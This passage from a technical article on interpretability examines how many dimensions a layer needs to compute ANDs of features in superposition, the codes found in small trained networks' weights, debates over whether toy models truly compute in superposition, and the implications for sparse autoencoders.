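| Expected number of errors | 3/2 | 16 k ln n | 5,380 |
| Probability of any error | 3/2 | 8 k ln n | 4,750 |
| Expected number of errors | Optimised | 4 k ln n | 3,430 |
| Probability of any error | Optimised | 2 k ln n | 3,180 |

The last column uses the full formulas, which also contain ln k. The simple constants are inaccurate at this size, where 2k ln n would give only 553 dimensions instead of 3,180.

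The 3,180 figure follows from the exact law of the readings. Let σ = √(k/d) be the size of the interference, and write λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(n − k)) for the extremes among the active and inactive features. The lowest score for a pair with both features active is about 2 − 2σλ₁. The highest score for a pair with only one active is about 1 + σλ₁ + σλ₀. A cut-off fits between them if

d > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

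As when reading single features, the best cut-off is above the midpoint. In simulations with 1,024 active features, n = 1,024⁴ and a width 35% above the estimated threshold, an optimised cut-off gave no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws, compared with two for the midpoint cut-off.

### Why errors arrive together

The two error criteria differ because the units share readings. Suppose "French" is active and, by chance, reads unusually high. Almost a million units pair "French" with an inactive feature, and all of them then have high scores. If one is wrong, many others probably are too. Most inputs may therefore have no errors while a few have very many, which keeps the average high.

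Li and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,024 active features and n = 1,024⁶⁴. With the midpoint cut-off and a width 50% above the threshold for error-free outputs, all 4,096 random draws were correct. The calculated expected number of errors per draw was still about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because of draws too rare to appear in any practical sample.

Treating errors as independent overestimates the width a layer needs to be usually right. In the example, kn pairs have exactly one active feature, but their scores depend on only k active and n − k inactive readings. The largest active reading and the largest inactive reading determine the worst pair, so the layer doesn't have kn separate chances to fail.

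These thresholds apply to random inputs. If someone who knows the dictionary chooses the active features, the required width is again of order k² log n when log k is much smaller than log n.

A later layer must also store any results it uses. With 20 active features, 190 of the 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairwise ANDs are active. Storing all the possible ANDs in a new random code that a threshold layer can read would take about 21,000 dimensions. The next round of ANDs would have almost 18,000 active features. A network of fixed width can therefore pass on only some combinations.

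### Codewords in the weights

The codewords in Adler and Shavit's construction are binary superimposed codes, as in group testing. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for similar codes in small trained networks. In their feature channel coding hypothesis, the codeword of a computed feature is the set of neurons that its inputs share. If the feature is an AND of its inputs, every neuron in the set computes that same AND.

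One of their networks had 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it on an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The raw weight matrix looks random, but a pattern appears after two steps:

1. Put the columns of inputs that belong to the same AND side by side.
2. Keep only the neurons with positive weights to the output.

The two columns of each pair then have almost identical signs. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which form the codeword for their AND. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs and share only neurons 0 and 4, so activating them together gives a much weaker signal. Neurons with negative output weights also help by detecting an input whose partner is missing.

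This sorting requires knowing the formula, but the weights alone are enough to recover it, without activations or an SAE. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of each input's column of weights, then matched each input with the one whose column was most similar. This almost always identified every pair when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

Adler and colleagues then tested how many codes would fit, using ORs of up to 64 ANDs with four inputs each. In networks with 32 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, about half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of those neurons' input weights were positive, which leaves about 256 positive input weights. A neuron needs four of these to serve an AND, so there are enough for about 64 pairings of a neuron with an AND, or two neurons per AND when there are 32 ANDs. Trained networks came close to this number,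 and their errors began to rise at about 32 ANDs. Networks with 16 and 64 hidden neurons also began to fail when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The researchers found no sign that the networks switched to another strategy once the codes ran out.

These experiments show that training can produce shared codes, but not that trained networks compute many more features than they have neurons. Errors appeared just as the number of ANDs passed the number of neurons, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition. The evidence for codes is also weaker in crowded networks. With 32 hidden neurons and 64 ANDs, there is room for one neuron per AND, which random signs would give anyway.

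The packing argument suggests that spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should help. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) finds that adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed reduces the expected overlap between codes.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A toy model by Braun and colleagues seemed to provide an example. It had 100 inputs, each usually zero, and had to output the ReLU of every input using 50 neurons. Without superposition, the obvious solution is to compute 50 outputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained model had a lower error, so it appeared to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

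*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The model stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection added them directly to the output. Because of the overlaps, each input leaked into the outputs for others, so the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where the matrix M corrects for the leakage.

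The advantage over the obvious solution grew with M up to a point, and disappeared when the researchers removed M. When they took a model trained with M and trained it further without M, its error immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. This rules out the possibility that M only helped training find a solution in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (a contributor to the critique) then removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. The network now computed all 100 outputs about equally well, and the obvious solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's. Every exponent they tried above 2 had a similar effect, while squared error still led the network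 to ignore half the inputs.

The new network also used codewords. Each input strongly activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When the researchers moved one input's activation values onto another input's codeword, the largest output was always the second input's. A description of the network using the codewords and only three numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. Hand-designed codes did about as well, so the exact choice of neurons mattered little.

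The original model therefore doesn't appear to compute in superposition, while the modified one probably does. The choice of loss matters more here than in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where squared error was enough to make a network *store* features in superposition. Loss also made a difference in the small networks in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. Those trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible mean squared interference, while those trained with the fourth power of the error were within 0.02% of the minimum. Language models are trained with neither loss, so these experiments don't establish which kind of solution those models learn.

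### What this means for a sparse autoencoder

An SAE may find features that the network never uses. Random layers make every pairwise AND linearly readable, so a successful probe for "French recipe" could be detecting a by-product of the previous layer. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the network uses the concept. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the network's computation. To support the stronger claims, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

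An SAE also doesn't show how a network computes a feature. It might find "French", "recipe" and "French recipe" in successive layers without showing whether the last is an AND or a weighted sum of the other two, or merely occurs with them. Adler and colleagues criticize SAEs and related methods for this, and read the operation from the weights instead. So far, they have done this only for small networks whose tasks they chose.

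If a random code is wide enough for the next layer to compute any AND reliably, it is also wide enough for a one-layer SAE with the true dictionary to find every active feature. In the example with a million features, computing every pairwise AND takes at least 3,180 dimensions, while reading every feature with a threshold layer takes about 1,190. The reverse doesn't hold, because at 2,000 dimensions an SAE could find every feature, but a single threshold layer would get some of the ANDs wrong.

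Counting parameters also suggests how large an SAE's dictionary might need to be. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer of width d can store and compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, and recommend dictionaries of that order. For a width of 4,096, this is about 17 million features. The estimate is an upper limit, and a network may use far fewer.

If a network corrects small errors, its predictions should also withstand an SAE's reconstruction error up to some size and worsen quickly beyond it. A researcher could test this by adding a growing fraction of the SAE's error to the original activation vector and measuring the model's predictions at each step. A steady decline from the start would count against error correction.
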